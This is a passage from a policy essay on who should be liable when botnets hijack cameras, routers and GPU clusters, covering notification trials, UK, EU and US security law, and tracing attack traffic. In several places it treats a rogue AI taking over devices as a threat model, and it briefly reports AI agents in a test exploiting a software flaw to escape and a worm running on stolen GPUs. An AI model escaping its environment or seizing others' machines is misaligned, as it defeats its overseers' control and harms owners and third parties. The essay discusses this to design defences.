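| Email | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No warning | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Business customers, no warning | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Email had no detectable effect. Quarantine helped, but most of the devices would have been clean within two weeks anyway, so the provider had to quarantine five or six customers to get one extra device clean by then. The difference was larger after five days, when 88 per cent of the quarantined customers' devices were clean, compared with 60 per cent in the group that was not notified.

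Switching a device off erases Mirai, which stays in temporary memory. This partly explains why so many devices recovered without a warning. These recoveries should not last, because the weakness that let the malware in is still there. When Çetin and colleagues restarted infected devices in a laboratory, most were infected again within an hour. Yet of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial, only five had another infection in the following five months. The researchers could not explain the difference.

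The figures for business customers suggest that firms are not necessarily quicker than households to get rid of malware. Çetin and colleagues think firms restart their equipment less often, which would leave the malware in place for longer. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that a small firm that never restarts its door camera could be a worse risk than a family that unplugs its own before going on holiday.

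A second trial, reported in *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021), tested what people do after a warning. A Dutch provider and its subsidiary asked customers with Mirai infections to take five steps: identify the smart devices in the home, change their passwords, restart them, reset the router and change its password. The researchers then surveyed 95 of the 177 customers by phone. Of the 50 who had received a warning, 92 per cent said they had taken at least one step, but only 24 per cent said they had taken all five. Some took other steps that worked, such as permanently disconnecting the device.

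Of those 50 customers, 43 removed the infection, compared with 23 of the 45 who received no warning. Taking all five steps raised the probability of success by 32 per cent. A mail server failure left only 16 people in the email group, too few to tell whether email works better than Çetin and colleagues found.

When asked why they had acted, about half of the quarantined customers said only that they wanted their internet connection back. Of everyone who had received a warning, only 22 per cent gave a reason that involved other people. Anderson's prediction that people would pay little to stop their computers attacking someone else looks about right, but cutting off owners' connections gives them a reason of their own to act.

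*Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019) tested the same methods on servers that were vulnerable but not infected, which attackers could use to amplify floods of traffic. Of the quarantined customers, 87 per cent fixed the weakness, compared with 76 per cent of those who received only an email and just over half of those who heard nothing. Quarantine can therefore work before an attacker exploits a weakness, provided someone can find the weakness from outside.

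### Malware that survives a restart

Mirai is easy to remove, so these trials may overstate how well owners can clean their devices. QSnatch, which infects storage devices made by QNAP, survives a restart and blocks updates. *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* (Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues, 2022) compared 228 customers with QSnatch to 107 with Mirai and 425 with malware on Windows computers. The median infection lasted 76 days for QSnatch and one day for Mirai. After 180 days, about 30 per cent of the QSnatch infections and none of the Mirai infections remained.

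QNAP's advice on removing QSnatch listed 84 actions. The internet provider condensed these to nine steps, and 35 of the 57 customers interviewed said their part of the work took an hour or less, but most of them worked in IT. An accountant or a shopkeeper would probably need longer, or have to pay someone to do it.

The study also has better news for lawmakers: the interviewed customers tended to clean their devices soon after a warning arrived, and some set aside time at the weekend to do it. A change of computer system at the provider delayed some of the warnings, so for much of the 76 days the owner did not know about the problem.

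### Delivering the warning

Email is a poor way to notify someone of a legal duty. Çetin and colleagues interviewed 16 customers who had been sent an email, and only 6 remembered reading it. All 18 of the quarantined customers they interviewed remembered reading the notice. Some email recipients suspected a scam, as did some users emailed by the Japanese website. If the law presumed that owners had read their email, many would be liable for ignoring a warning they had never seen.

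Quarantine gets customers' attention but can harm them. Of the 137 customers the provider quarantined before and during the trial, 22 complained that they could not work. Some were running small businesses from a household connection and lost money. Providers can instead use a "leaky" quarantine, which blocks only malicious traffic. This would be fairer to a small firm, though the owner might find it easier to ignore.

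The provider also has to know about the infection. The one in the trial relied on daily reports from Shadowserver, a non-profit that tracks infected machines. On a typical day, these reports covered only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers' own sensors detected. Providers also don't always pass on what they know. *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (2012) cites a survey in which Dutch providers notified or quarantined only about 10 per cent of infected customers, although they claimed to notify all those they knew about. The cost of support helps to explain their reluctance. The paper also cites a medium-sized provider that spent 1 to 2 per cent of its revenue on security-related support calls.

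Under Japan's NOTICE programme, a national research institute looks for vulnerable or infected devices and tells the participating internet providers, who identify the owners and warn them. *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT* (2022) describes this arrangement and notes that providers lack incentives to keep such devices secure. NOTICE can warn households before an attack, but they have no legal duty to respond.

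Finland's cyber security centre automatically sends operators reports of infected machines on their networks. Finnish law also requires the holder of a device that endangers a network or its users to correct the problem without delay and, if necessary, disconnect the device. Telecoms companies have the same obligation for their networks. Finland has long had few infected computers by international standards, but it also has capable operators and a small market, so the law may be only part of the reason. The rule is still a useful model because it requires the owner to stop the danger without specifying how.

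### Four things an owner can do

The trials suggest a short list of duties for households and small firms:

- Change a factory password when setting up a device, if the device allows it.
- Leave automatic updates switched on, or install an update when the device says that one is available.
- Disconnect or replace a device within, say, six months of a clear notice that security updates have ended.
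- Within two days of a warning that reaches the owner, disconnect the suspect device or accept a quarantine, and reconnect it only after repairing it.

The last duty separates stopping the harm from repairing the device. It would be unfair to expect an ordinary family to complete 84 actions in two days, but most people can unplug a device. In the study by Çetin and colleagues, about 40 per cent of the quarantined customers told the provider that they had disconnected something, even though many misunderstood the problem. About a third, for example, ran antivirus software on a computer, which doesn't remove an infection from a camera.

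Finding the right device to unplug is harder, because the provider can usually see only that something in the home is infected. Rodríguez and colleagues (2021) asked customers which device they suspected and could check 36 of the answers against a search engine for connected devices. Of those, 35 matched. This suggests most owners can guess well, at least if they have few devices. An owner who guesses wrong should have another chance, since the next report will show that the infection is still active.

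The list needs two exceptions. Investigators also found x.cpe on telehealth devices, and a patient should not have to disconnect medical equipment before a replacement arrives. Poorer households may be unable to replace an old router, and for them a voucher would probably achieve more than a lawsuit. August and Tunca similarly found that subsidies can work better than liability.

Under this list, the accounting firm would be liable for keeping the factory password on its camera. The owner of an x.cpe box would have no duty to act until a warning arrived, and would then have two days to unplug it.

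### Duties before and after a warning

A lawmaker could drop the first three duties and rely on warnings alone, as Knake proposed. Households would not have to do anything until someone contacted them, and would then know exactly what to do. A general duty of care applies from the day the owner buys the device, but what it requires stays vague until a court rules on a particular case.

When a botnet's size is steady, it equals the number of devices infected per day multiplied by the average number of days each stays infected. If an attacker infects 100 devices a day and they stay infected for 108 days on average, as with QSnatch, the botnet has 10,800 devices. If every owner received a warning and acted on it, so that infections lasted 14 days on average, the botnet would shrink to 1,400. A general duty that halved the number of new infections would leave 5,400.

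The warnings appear much less effective once unreported infections are included. If only one owner in ten received a warning, the average infection would last 98.6 days and the botnet would still have 9,860 devices. The real share would be higher than a tenth over several weeks, because a device missing from one day's report may appear in the next. Spending more on detection could therefore reduce the botnet more than raising damages for owners who ignore warnings.

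Warnings, like Knake's proposal, also come too late to stop an attack that takes hours, because the median infection lasted 26 hours even in quarantine. A warning-based duty is useful mainly against an attacker, human or AI, who needs to keep control of machines for weeks.

Households therefore need both kinds of duty, with the earlier one limited to the first three items on the list. A full duty of reasonable care would let judges assess them in hindsight, and after a disaster a judge can nearly always think of one more precaution. It is fair to require more of a firm with its own IT staff.

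### Safe harbours in Ohio and Texas

Some American states offer firms protection from lawsuits if they follow a recognised security standard. Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, gives a firm a defence when someone sues it for inadequate security after a data breach. The Act does not require firms to adopt a security programme, but to use the defence a firm must have a written one that reasonably conforms to one of several named frameworks, such as those of the US standards agency NIST. What the programme must contain depends on the firm's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data. If a framework changes, the firm has a year to conform to the new version.

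Texas followed with a law for businesses with fewer than 250 employees, in force since September 2025. Its requirements come in three tiers:

| Employees | What the firm must have in place |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | Simplified measures, including password policies and staff training |
| 20 to 99 | The basic group of the CIS Controls, a widely used checklist (56 safeguards) |
| 100 to 249 | A recognised framework, much as in Ohio |

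The Texan tiers are easier for a small firm to understand, but the reward is smaller than in Ohio, where the defence can defeat the whole negligence claim. A firm that qualifies in Texas avoids exemplary damages, the extra sum a court can award as punishment, but must still compensate its victims. Texas courts normally award exemplary damages only for fraud, malice or gross negligence, so a firm with a working security programme was already unlikely to owe them.

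It is hard to tell whether either law has made firms more secure. Neither requires firms to register, so there is no official count of those that rely on it, and published rulings on Ohio's defence are scarce. One likely reason rulings are scarce is that the firm has to prove it met the standard. The phrase "reasonably conforms" is likely to lead to a dispute between experts, which a small firm may be unable to afford even if it would win. Owners of locked handguns can prove their immunity much more cheaply.

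Neither law would help the accounting firm against the families of the ambulance patients, because both concern breaches of personal data. A legislature could write a law for hijacked equipment that combined Texas's tiers with Ohio's stronger defence. With a dozen employees, the firm could then defeat a negligence claim over an attack through a secret flaw if it met the requirements for its tier and applied its password policy to everything it connected to the internet, including the camera. A policy that covered only office computers should not qualify.

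A safe harbour's requirements also have to be updated as attacks change, since a firm could satisfy every item on last year's checklist and still be easy for an adaptive worm to infect. Ohio's one-year allowance is sensible for paperwork but far too long for installing an urgent fix.

### Would the duty push people towards large companies?

People can avoid the risk of being liable for a neglected machine by not owning one. A family could move its files from a home storage device to a cloud company, and a small firm could replace its server with a managed service. If enough people did this, as many German cafés did with their Wi-Fi, a few companies would run most of the world's computers, and Buterin's rule would work against his aim of decentralisation.

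The QSnatch study gives this objection some support. People buy home storage devices to avoid depending on a cloud company. Most owners in the study were IT professionals, yet the median infection lasted 76 days. Less skilled owners would have good reason to give up their devices. Paperwork adds to the pressure on small firms because its cost hardly depends on a firm's size. If a written security programme cost $3,000 a year (an invented figure), a firm with five employees would pay $600 per employee, while a firm with 1,000 would pay $3.

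One reply is that spreading devices across many homes does not decentralise control if the devices are insecure. The x.cpe boxes were in more than a million homes, but by Google's account one company could send commands to all of them. A rogue AI that hijacked them would have the same power. Each owner who shuts out intruders regains control of a machine, so losing some home equipment may be acceptable if owners really control the rest.

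Owners can also keep their equipment up to date when no large company maintains its software. Rodríguez and colleagues ran their five-step trial in May and June 2019, while attackers were exploiting a flaw in Domoticz, free open-source home automation software for small computers. Its developers released a fixed version that May. Eight of the 45 surveyed customers who had received no warning from their provider said they had updated their software anyway. This is a small number from a technically minded group, but it shows that owners can respond to a notice from a volunteer project, not only to one from a manufacturer.

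Customers who move to the cloud still have some duties. Those whose credentials were stolen had already moved their computing to Google, and they still had to protect their keys. A large provider is usually better at installing updates than a household, but a flaw in its systems can expose millions of customers at once. For Buterin, who worries about concentrated power, that is a serious drawback, even if a few large operators would find it easier to shut out a rogue AI.

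Careful drafting could reduce the pull towards large companies. The law could treat a device as supported for as long as anyone maintains secure software for it, including volunteers who take over after the manufacturer stops. It could let owners hire a local technician to look after a machine that stays in their building. Households and the smallest firms could rely on the four duties without writing anything down. Quarantine needs limits too, because it lets an internet provider cut people off. In the trial by Çetin and colleagues, customers could end a quarantine themselves by filling in a form, and lost that option only after two further quarantines within 30 days.

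## Dividing the duty with manufacturers and large operators

Changing a factory password, the first duty on the list for owners, is necessary only because some manufacturers give every device the same one. Britain, the European Union and California now regulate the companies that sell connected devices. Britain and the EU also regulate large operators, such as cloud companies and telephone networks. None of these laws makes the owner of a hijacked camera pay the people it harmed. They matter for Buterin's rule because charging owners for weaknesses that only the seller could have removed would be unfair and mostly useless. The laws also leave some equipment that nobody is required to secure.

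### Britain's three requirements

The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, or PSTI Act, covers consumer products that can connect to the internet or another network. The government's guidance, *Regulations: consumer connectable product security*, explains that it has applied since 29 April 2024 to manufacturers, importers, retailers and companies that put their own brand on someone else's product. It has three security requirements:

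- Devices must not have universal default passwords or passwords that are easy to guess.
- The manufacturer must publish instructions for reporting security problems.
- The manufacturer must publish the minimum period for which it will supply security updates.

The third requirement sets no minimum length for the update period, so a manufacturer can comply by announcing that updates will stop after a year.

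The ban on default passwords would have prevented the accounting firm's mistake if the firm had bought its camera after April 2024 and the same model was on sale to consumers. The Act doesn't cover equipment sold only to businesses, or most laptops and desktop computers, medical devices, smart meters and, since February 2025, most vehicles. TechUK's *Government responds to the Call for Views on Enterprise Connected Device Security* (2026) reports that the government published its response to a consultation on business equipment in April 2026. In the *Call for views on enterprise connected device security*, the government asks manufacturers to follow voluntary principles for now. It also promises to assess regulation, because respondents thought voluntary adoption would not be enough.

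The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the Act. According to its *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024), OPSS can order a company to comply, stop sales or recall products. It can also fine a company up to £10 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, plus up to £20,000 for each day the breach continues after the payment deadline. The fines go into the government's general account, so OPSS, unlike the senders of the German warning letters, has no financial reason to hunt for trivial breaches. The victims of a hijacked camera receive none of the money.

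OPSS does not appear to have used these powers formally. Its six-monthly enforcement lists show no action over the security of a connected product between April 2024 and March 2026, though OPSS sometimes adds cases later. It did enforce other rules in that period. In November 2024, a court fined the yacht maker Sunseeker £240,000 after OPSS prosecuted it over timber imports, and in October 2025 OPSS banned an Ethernet cable from sale because its fire rating was worse than the company had declared.

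The lists leave out cases that OPSS settles with advice alone, which it does not publish under its enforcement policy (OPSS, 2026). Squire Patton Boggs' *OPSS delivery report 2025-2026* (2026) notes that the regulator resolved more than 14,000 cases that year across all its product rules, mostly through advice and support. OPSS reports that it completed over 100 assessments of connected products that year and checked more than 200 manufacturers' policies for handling reports of flaws. It describes this as building evidence for future enforcement and does not say how many products failed.

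It is therefore too early to tell whether the fines deter anyone. The maximum is large, but OPSS has not publicly fined anybody. The Act may still have worked through retailers, since they are also bound by it and a large chain has good reason to refuse products that break the law. Evidence may come from the government's interim review of the Act, for which the IoT Security Foundation's *PSTI roundtable* invited companies to describe their experience in August 2026.

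### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is much more demanding, but most of it does not apply until 11 December 2027. It covers nearly all hardware and software that connects to a network, including business equipment. Manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, use secure default settings and, where suitable, switch on automatic security updates. They will also have to fix flaws throughout a support period, which must last at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time, and show buyers when that period ends. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to TechTarget's *EU Cyber Resilience Act reporting*.

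Until then, narrower EU rules apply to wireless devices. Wi-Fi cameras sold in the EU since August 2025 must not harm the network or misuse its resources. This comes close to banning the sale of cameras that are easy to hijack for a botnet.

The CRA's reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, and the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains the steps. A manufacturer that learns that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For a severe security incident, the final report is due within a month. Each report goes to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally shares the report with its counterparts wherever the product is on sale,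 but can delay this if sharing it would be dangerous.

Manufacturers file these reports on the Single Reporting Platform, a website that ENISA runs. It opened on the day the duty began, and ENISA published its address only the day before. An independent guide, cyberresilienceact.eu's *With Reporting Due on 11 September 2026, ENISA's Single Reporting Platform* (2026), adds that the first version could not accept voluntary reports or connect directly to companies' own software. It also had no field for when the manufacturer became aware of the flaw, which is when the 24 hours begin. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* records an upgrade on 4 November but does not give the number of reports. Many small manufacturers may not have known that they had to file reports. TechTarget cites an ENISA survey in which only 66 per cent of respondents from small and medium-sized firms had heard of the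 CRA.

The duty to report extends to all products in the regulation's scope that reached the market before 11 December 2027, with no exception for discontinued models. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says that the duty applies to older products if they are still available on the market, but the regulation supports a consultant quoted by TechTarget, who says that a device shipped in 2019 counts if people still use it. The duty to fix flaws does not extend to these older products, so a manufacturer may have to report that criminals are taking over its 2019 router without being required to fix it.

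The reports could still help owners. Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the flaw and any steps users can take to protect themselves. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that this notice can depend on the level of risk and need not be a public announcement. The manufacturer may know of the danger before an internet provider does, and can sometimes show a message on the device or in its app.

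The definition of an actively exploited flaw may need revising as AI systems do more of the hacking, because it requires reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used the flaw. The company that makes Artifactory, the program whose flaw let OpenAI's agents out, could argue that the escape was a test gone wrong, with no malicious actor involved. Lawmakers could avoid this argument by requiring a report whenever anyone or anything exploits a flaw without the owner's permission.

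### Suing the manufacturer under the new Product Liability Directive

Fines do not compensate the ambulance patients' families, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive might. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain kinds of damage caused by defective products, including software and AI systems. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the cybersecurity requirements relevant to the product's safety.

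Article 13 is the most important provision for hijacked equipment. Under it, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, and the directive's preamble gives the exploitation of a security flaw as an example. Suppose a patient's family suffers €400,000 of loss covered by the directive, and a court thinks the attacker is 90 per cent to blame. The manufacturer of the defective cameras would still owe the family €400,000, though it could try to recover some of this from the attacker or, if national law allows, from a careless camera owner. Article 13 is the opposite of the English rule from the blocked washbasin case, where the stranger's act ended the landlord's strict liability.

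Causation is also easier to show against a manufacturer. Each owner in the ambulance attack contributed one device in 50,000. If all the cameras were the same model, one company's defect made the whole attack possible. Even if 20 companies had supplied equal numbers, each would account for 5 per cent, the lowest threshold Heverly mentioned for owners. The family would still have to prove the defect and its connection to the death. But a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence when ordered to.

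The directive limits who can claim and for what:

- Only natural persons have a claim, so the ambulance service could not recover its own costs.
- It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, and data used for professional purposes.
- It does not cover purely economic loss.
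- The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for some injuries that take a long time to appear.

Free software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt. A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. This defence will probably get weaker for security flaws, because as AI systems find more of them, it becomes harder to prove that nobody could have found a particular one.

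If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can sue the importer instead, or in some circumstances the company that stored and shipped the product. An AI developer could be liable under the same rules if its product was defective. But the rules might not cover a model that had never left the developer's test environment, because a company can escape liability by showing that it had not placed the product on the market or put it into service.

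Britain has not adopted the directive. The Law Commission is reviewing British product liability law, and CMS's *Office for Product Safety and Standards* (2026) reported plans for a consultation in the second half of 2026.

### Cloud companies, data centres and telephone networks

Product rules matter less for a large GPU cluster, where security depends mostly on the operator. The EU regulates operators through NIS2, its second directive on the security of network and information systems. An industry specialist quoted by TechTarget says NIS2 is about securing organisations, while the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is about securing products.

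NIS2 applies to organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health, water and digital infrastructure. It mostly covers those with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in annual turnover and assets, though some providers, such as telephone networks, are covered whatever their size. Covered organisations must manage their security risks, including by controlling access, handling incidents, keeping backups and checking suppliers. They must also report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours. Countries must set maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover for the most important organisations, and €7 million or 1.4 per cent for the others, whichever is higher in each case.

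Much of the early enforcement of NIS2 was against governments. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write it into national law, and the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for failing to do so fully. In May 2025 the Commission warned 19 of them again. Regulators in those countries started late and have had little time to build a record of fines.

A fine of this size can be a good incentive if the regulator can impose it for carelessness before a disaster happens. The firm with the GPU cluster in the earlier example could spend $150,000 a year on precautions that would prevent 80 per cent of the harm from a takeover, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. If the firm faced a $10 million fine only after a takeover, the precautions would reduce its expected fine by $8,000 a year, so it would not buy them. If a regulator could inspect the cluster at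 any time, a 1.5 per cent yearly chance of the same fine for carelessness would be enough to justify the cost.

NIS2 does not cover some of the machines that a rogue AI would find most useful. Its data centre category covers companies that provide data centres as a service, so a firm that runs GPUs only for itself may fall outside NIS2 unless it belongs to another listed sector. The research organisation category excludes universities, although member states can choose to include them. A university cluster might therefore be unregulated even if it has as many GPUs as a regulated cloud company.

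Britain still has regulations based on the first version of the EU directive. In November 2025 the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to extend them to data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. As introduced, it allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover for serious breaches, and required an initial report of an incident within 24 hours.

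The bill covered data centres that a company runs for its own use, but only those with a capacity of at least 10 megawatts. If each GPU, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, uses 1.4 kilowatts, a centre just below that threshold could hold about 7,000 GPUs. At 13 GPUs per copy, it could run more than 500 copies of the largest downloadable models at once. A threshold based on electricity makes sense for protecting the economy from power cuts and failed servers, but a lawmaker worried about rogue AI would want a much lower one.

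Telephone and internet companies have separate duties under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 and can be fined up to 10 per cent of turnover for breaching them. The Act mainly covers the companies' own networks and services, and does not require them to quarantine a customer's infected camera. The government began reviewing the Act in August with its *Call for evidence on the impact and effectiveness* (2026).

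### State law and federal cases in the United States

The United States has no general law like the CRA, but a California law took effect in January 2020, more than four years before the British one. It requires manufacturers of connected devices sold in the state to include "reasonable" security features suited to the device. If people can log in to the device from outside the local network, the manufacturer meets the standard by giving each unit its own password or by making the user set one before first use. The second option is useful for the accounting firm because the owner cannot forget to set a password on a camera that will not work until someone does.

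The Californian law does not specify how long manufacturers must provide updates. Only government lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can enforce it, so the ambulance patients' families could not use it to sue. It sets no specific fine and does not seem to have led to a prominent case.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought cases under a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2016 it settled with the router maker ASUS, whose weak security had let intruders into the storage devices of about 12,900 customers. ASUS had to accept independent security audits for 20 years. The FTC also sued D-Link, which makes routers and cameras. In 2017 a judge dismissed the claim that D-Link's poor security was unfair to consumers, because the FTC had not identified anyone who had actually been harmed. The case continued on the claim that D-Link had misled buyers, and in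 2019 the company agreed to a security programme and ten years of outside assessments, but paid no fine.

These cases protect customers from the companies they bought from, but do little for third parties. In its 2024 case against Verkada, which sells security cameras to businesses, for example, the FTC alleged, among other things, that a hacker had installed Mirai on a Verkada server and used it to attack other computers. Verkada agreed to improve its security, but the $2.95 million it paid was for marketing emails that broke the law on spam.

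In March 2026 the FCC added foreign-made consumer routers to its list of equipment it considers a risk to national security, which generally prevents new models from being approved for sale. The rule is based on where a router is made, not directly on whether it is secure, and it does not remove routers already in people's homes. In February the cybersecurity agency CISA had ordered federal civilian agencies to replace routers, firewalls and similar devices that no longer receive security updates. That order is closer to Buterin's idea because it requires the owners of old equipment to act, but it applies only to the government's own machines.

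### What owners could still be liable for

Most of these rules apply either when equipment is sold or to organisations above a certain size. The table shows what they do about different causes of hijacking and what a duty on owners could add.

| Cause of the hijacking | Who already has to act | What an owner could be liable for |
|---|---|---|
| Shared factory password on a new camera | The seller, in Britain and California | Replacing a strong password with a weak one |
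| Flaw found during the support period | The manufacturer, in the EU from December 2027 | Switching off or ignoring the update |
| Flaw found after support has ended | Usually nobody | Keeping the device connected after clear notice |
| Flaw in a device whose manufacturer has closed | Sometimes an importer | The same |
| Login page or password exposed by the owner | Nobody, unless the owner is a regulated operator | The careless setting |
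| Intruder in a university's GPU cluster | Often nobody | Failing to secure the cluster |

Old devices are the largest gap for households, and it will take years to close. A camera sold in November 2027 will never have to meet the CRA's design rules, even if it stays in use until 2040. The CRA requires a manufacturer that is going out of business to warn its users beforehand if it can, but nobody has to take over the updates. A company that plants a backdoor, as Google believes happened with the x.cpe boxes, is unlikely to obey any of these laws. In all these cases, the owner may be the only person who can disconnect the device.

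Owners also make mistakes that sellers can't fully prevent. An administrator can put a secure server's login page on the public internet, and a programmer can publish a password by accident, as some Hugging Face users did. Sellers can make such mistakes less likely with better default settings, which Google eventually adopted for its API keys. But administrators have to be able to change a server's settings, so some of the responsibility stays with the owner.

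The published support date is a convenient basis for dividing the duty. Suppose a manufacturer sells a camera in the EU in January 2028 and promises updates until January 2033. If an attacker takes it over in 2030 through a flaw that the manufacturer never fixed, the owner should owe nothing. If a fix was available but the owner had switched off automatic updates, the owner is at fault. If the attack happens in 2034, the owner should be liable only if they had received clear notice, from the device or its manufacturer, that support was over and had been given six months to replace the camera.

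Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person could still have a claim against the manufacturer even after 2033, until January 2038, if the camera lacked an update it needed to be safe. The manufacturer would probably reply that nobody can expect a camera to be safe after its advertised support has ended. A statute should settle this in advance, because otherwise a family might have to sue both parties to find out which is responsible.

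Dividing the duty by date also gives manufacturers a reason to end support early, because doing so would move the risk to their customers. The CRA's five-year minimum support period limits this problem. Britain has no such minimum, so a manufacturer there could promise one year of updates for a camera and leave the owner responsible after that. Britain would need to set a minimum support period before making owners liable.

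For large operators, owner liability would mainly add compensation, which fines do not provide. It would also apply to operators that the regulations do not cover, such as universities and firms with their own GPU clusters. An operator already subject to NIS2 should not have to satisfy a second list of precautions. A court could accept compliance with NIS2 as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof, because the directive leaves much of the detail to each organisation's own risk assessment.

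## Proving the hijacking and dividing the damages

Before the ambulance patients' families can sue the accounting firm over its hijacked camera, they have to identify the firm from whatever record exists of the traffic that overwhelmed the dispatch system. They then have to show that its camera took part in the attack and that the firm was careless, and persuade a court to put a figure on the firm's share of the harm.

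### From a traffic log to a name

Each packet of data sent over the internet carries a source address, which an attacker can forge if the sending network does not check it. Radware's *Was it Aisuru?*, by a company that sells protection against DDoS attacks, therefore calls attribution by source address "fundamentally unreliable". Dobbins (2025), in *ASERT Threat Summary*, reaches the opposite conclusion about Aisuru, a botnet of home routers, cameras and video recorders, because its software lacks the privileges needed to forge addresses and most of the infected devices are on home broadband networks that block forged packets by default. Both can be right, because Radware is describing DDoS attacks in general. The families are better off if the attacker used household devices like Aisuru's, since the source addresses are then more likely to be genuine.

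CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing* collects the results of tests that volunteers run on their own networks. Over the past year, the tests found signs that forged packets could leave 5 per cent of the address blocks tested in the United States, 12.6 per cent in Brazil and 14.6 per cent in India. These figures may be too low for infected routers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Source Address Validation Deployment Status* that many volunteers run the test from behind a router, which may itself stop the forged packets.

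Even a genuine internet address may not identify a single customer. Older-style addresses are scarce, so many providers have large numbers of households share one, as Cloudflare's *One IP address, many users* explains. Europol (2017) warned that thousands of subscribers, and potentially hundreds of thousands, could share an address at the same time. Mounier, of Europol's cybercrime centre, reported in a presentation that year that most providers could not name a subscriber when given a legal order and an address. Address sharing has spread since then, according to *CGNAT frustrates all IP address-based technologies*, an article from SIDN, the Dutch domain registry.

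Providers can tell these customers apart if the victim also records the exact time and the source port, a number that distinguishes connections sharing an address. The victim needs to record only a sample of the packets. A camera that sends 10 megabits per second in packets of 650 bytes, a typical size for Aisuru, sends about 1,900 packets a second. Recording one packet in 10,000 would capture one from this camera about every five seconds, or about a dozen in a one-minute attack.

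The provider must also have kept a record of who was using that address and port. No general law in the United States requires this. The British government can order providers to keep such records for up to 12 months. The EU's Court of Justice struck down a blanket retention law in 2014, but accepted in April 2024 that member states may make providers keep address records under strict conditions. A family that grieves for months before finding a lawyer could easily be too late to obtain the records.

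Providers could do this faster by measuring attacks as they leave their own networks and immediately matching the traffic to customers. Dobbins recommends this, partly because outgoing floods disrupt the provider's other customers, but says that many providers have not set it up. A few companies could identify many owners this way. *Inside the 31 Tbps DDoS attack Aisuru botnet* reports that Cloudflare traced an attack in September 2025 to more than 404,000 genuine addresses on 14 networks. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) quotes an engineer who saw 500 gigabits of attack traffic come through Comcast alone.

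This process gives the families the name of a subscriber, who may not own the camera. The law could presume that subscribers are responsible for the devices on their connections unless they name someone else who controls those devices. German courts took roughly this approach to file-sharing.

### Evidence that a restart destroys

The camera may hold no evidence of the hijacking. Switching it off erases malware like Mirai, and a sensible law would require the owner to disconnect it. Any malware that investigators find later may belong to a different botnet from the one that caused the damage. Dobbins notes that when someone disrupts a botnet's control servers, successor botnets often take over the same devices.

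A court should therefore accept the provider's traffic records as proof that the camera took part. Evidence of carelessness lasts longer, because a factory password survives a restart. The owner will probably change the password after receiving a lawyer's letter, and the law should encourage that. American courts already refuse to treat a later repair as proof of earlier negligence. Once the password has been changed, the best evidence of the old one is a scan somebody made before the attack.

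### Showing that an AI was in control

If owners are liable only for hijackings by an AI, the families also have to prove that an AI rather than a person was controlling the camera, which receives the same commands either way. Radware says there is no reliable fingerprint even for telling one botnet from another.

Better evidence would come from the computers running the model. OpenAI could describe what its agents had done to Hugging Face because it was running them in its own tests. Guan and colleagues' worm ran on stolen GPUs, so no AI company would have had a record of it. Investigators might find the model's files and working notes on an infected server, but these would not show whether a person had given the first instruction.

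Finding a human attacker takes time too. In May 2026 Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of running Kimwolf, a botnet of millions of devices that had been attacking targets for six months. KrebsOnSecurity had named him in February. Under an AI-only rule, anyone suing the owners of those devices would have had to wait for an investigation like this, and would probably have lost if it found that a person was in control. This is a strong practical reason to cover hijacking by anyone. A lawmaker who insists on the narrower rule could presume that an AI was in control unless the owner shows otherwise, but owners are even less able than the families to find out who was in control.

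### The attacker who claims to be a victim

Some people who say malware took over their computer will be lying. In October 2003 an English jury acquitted Aaron Caffrey over an attack that had crippled the Port of Houston's web systems two years earlier. According to The Register's *Caffrey acquittal a setback for cybercrime prosecutions* (2003), both sides agreed that the attack came from his home computer. The prosecution said he had been aiming at another chat room user. Caffrey said intruders had controlled his computer with a Trojan, a malicious program disguised as something harmless, and had planted the evidence against him.

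Investigators found attack tools on the computer but no Trojan. SCL's *Driving a Trojan Horse and Cart through the Computer Misuse Act* (2004) explains that Caffrey argued the Trojan had deleted itself. The prosecution argued that no such technology existed. The jury took three hours to clear him. Neil Barrett, an expert witness for the prosecution, said afterwards that it was hard to counter the claim that "someone else did it and ran away".

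Karl Schofield had more evidence for his defence earlier that year. He was accused of possessing child abuse images, and Pinsent Masons' *Trojan horse defence results in child porn acquittal* reports that an expert proved there was a Trojan on his computer. Prosecutors accepted that the Trojan had probably downloaded the pictures. A court today could not insist on this kind of proof, because malware that vanishes is now common.

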